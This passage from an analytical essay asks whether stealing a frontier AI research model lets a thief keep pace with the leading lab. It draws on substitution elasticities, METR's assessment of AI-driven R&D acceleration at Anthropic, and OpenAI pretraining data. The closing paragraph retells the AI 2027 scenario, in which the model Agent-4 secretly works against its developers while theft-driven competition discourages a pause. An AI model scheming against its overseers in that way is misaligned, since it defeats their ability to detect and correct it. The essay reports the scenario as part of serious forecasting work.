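In the example, extra labour makes up for missing experiments moderately well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. More or better researchers can largely replace experiments when σ is above 1, but when it is close to zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments to test their ideas. The table repeats the example for different values of σ, with 1,000 human researchers on each side. The leader's speed with only its human staff is 100 in every row.

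| How well labour replaces experiments | Thief before the theft | Thief with the model | Leader with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very well (σ = 2.58) | 46 | 388 | 3,577 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 32 | 105 | 1,005 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 18 | 20 | 198 |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The theft makes the thief more than eight times as fast in the top row, 9 per cent faster in the third, and no faster in the bottom one. But in every row the thief moves at about a tenth of the leader's speed, because it has a tenth of the chips and therefore about a tenth of both inputs. Substitution therefore greatly affects how much the thief gains, but hardly affects whether it can keep up with the leader.

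The highest and lowest values of σ in the table are close to the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu published. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how much the companies increased research compute per employee as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily.

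They then accounted for the growth of frontier models, which increases the compute needed for each experiment near the frontier. When they counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

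Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu later found that OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute budget on final training runs, which suggests that the assumed ratio is far too low. The estimates wouldn't change if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they would if the true ratio changed over time. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-scale experiments in every year.

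The choice between the estimates also affects whether an intelligence explosion could happen without more chips. If labour can easily replace experiments, an explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model when φ + λ is greater than 1, a condition that earlier research found possible. If labour replaces experiments poorly, φ alone has to be greater than 1, which means that new ideas keep getting easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

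Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports that the scenario team answered the worry about experiments by surveying AI researchers, most of whom expected to work somewhat faster with many AI assistants but no extra compute. One reason, according to *TastyBench*, is that a researcher with good judgement picks the right experiment and learns more from the same chips.

A shortage of compute or staff could also hold a thief back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that compute is needed both to run the AI researchers and to train the resulting models, and that people can become the bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models improvements in AI as both getting more research out of each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. A thief benefits from past improvements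 of both kinds, but its own staff must do whatever the stolen model can't.

### How well AI does research

By 2025, AI had already made small improvements to the training of AI models. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found better methods and cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

A model that designed better experiments would be especially useful to a thief that is short of chips. In the square-root example, getting twice as much from each experiment would make research about 1.4 times as fast. But the leader would get the same benefit from the same model, so the thief wouldn't catch up.

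Researchers also have to judge which experiments are worth doing, and AI models are still not good at this. The *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), described on Anthropic's alignment blog, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers said which they preferred. Another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

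TASTE covers only safety research and measures agreement with researchers' opinions. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see who was right. Even so, the result suggests that a thief in 2026 would still need experienced people to tell a stolen model what to work on. *AI 2027* describes Agent-2 as needing the same kind of guidance.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A test like this doesn't measure how much AI speeds up a whole company. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

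Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

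*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can't check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, and if so, a thief would need more than the model to get the same speed-up.

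If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale reinforcement learning produced gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI, AI assistants may have contributed little to the acceleration. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it, but most of the evidence that would distinguish their effects is redacted.

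METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be adding to researchers' labour if it has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. A model's progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She takes two- to threefold as a rough range and squares it, giving labour and experiments equal importance, to get a four- to ninefold increase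 in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

Those self-reports are weak evidence because people are often wrong about how much a tool helps them. Thomas Kwa drew a more cautious conclusion from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarise his argument that this implies an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone.

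If Cotra is right, labour must be a better substitute for experiments than the third row of the table assumes. With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the speed at which methods improve, which is less than the 2.5- to 3-fold increase she calculates. That would favour the first two rows, where stealing a research model is well worth the effort.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He still thinks progress could slow later, either because experiments become scarce or because new methods work only in larger training runs.

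### What OpenAI's pretraining data add

OpenAI's pretraining results show a much larger acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same set of code from OpenAI's own files, which the company had kept out of the training data. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better.

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

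This doesn't show that OpenAI's models were becoming seven times as useful, or that AI was doing the research. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. METR pointed out on 5 December that two broader capability indexes show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's explanation, offered only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem.

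The date of the change also fits gw's more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up on delayed pretraining work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence about automated research, because it examined how Anthropic's staff used AI as well as how fast its models improved.

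### Whether a stolen research model ages faster

A research model seems likely to become outdated faster than other models, because the leader uses each version to build the next. Dean expects a lead in this kind of AI to compound, and thinks this will push American companies to improve their security. Suppose the leader's newest model learns twice as much from each experiment every three months. A six-month-old copy would then learn only a quarter as much per experiment as the newest model. A thief trying to catch up with that copy and a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many experiments, so it would learn about a fortieth as much as the leader.

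However, a stolen research model, unlike a stolen translation model, can help the thief build a better version. In the square-root example, the thief's research is slightly faster than the leader's was before automation. If its models improved at about the rate the leader's did then, they would gain about two points a month on Epoch's index. Open-weight models improve at the same rate, so the thief would keep its 14-point lead over them instead of losing it after seven months. This estimate favors the thief because it ignores the thief's smaller supply of chips for training and assumes that open-weight developers don't get equally good AI researchers of their own.

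So the stolen model could fall behind the leader's newest one faster, while any model the thief could download might take longer to catch up with it.

The leader's advantage might also run out. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of AI that makes research 100 times as fast. If human researchers would have needed five to ten years to reach the limits of what better methods can do, the AI would get there in about 18 to 37 days. A thief working at a tenth of that speed would take six months to a year. Once both had reached those limits, the thief's methods would be as good as the leader's, and chips would account for most of the remaining difference. Catching up would help the thief only if nothing decisive happened first, and Aschenbrenner feared that a few months would be long enough for something decisive to happen.

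If the leader's research keeps accelerating, the thief will probably be left behind. The thief has a better chance if ideas soon become harder to find, because the leader's extra speed would then produce less progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and thinks the real world is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. This suggests that stolen weights will become outdated faster, at least for the next year. But METR's data cover one company over a short period, and Davidson's worry about later bottlenecks remains plausible.

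A thief that never catches up could still affect what the leader does. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain researchers find signs in September 2027 that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it until they understand what is wrong. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind, and a pause could let it take the lead. China's theft of a model has left OpenBrain with much less time to deal with Agent-4.
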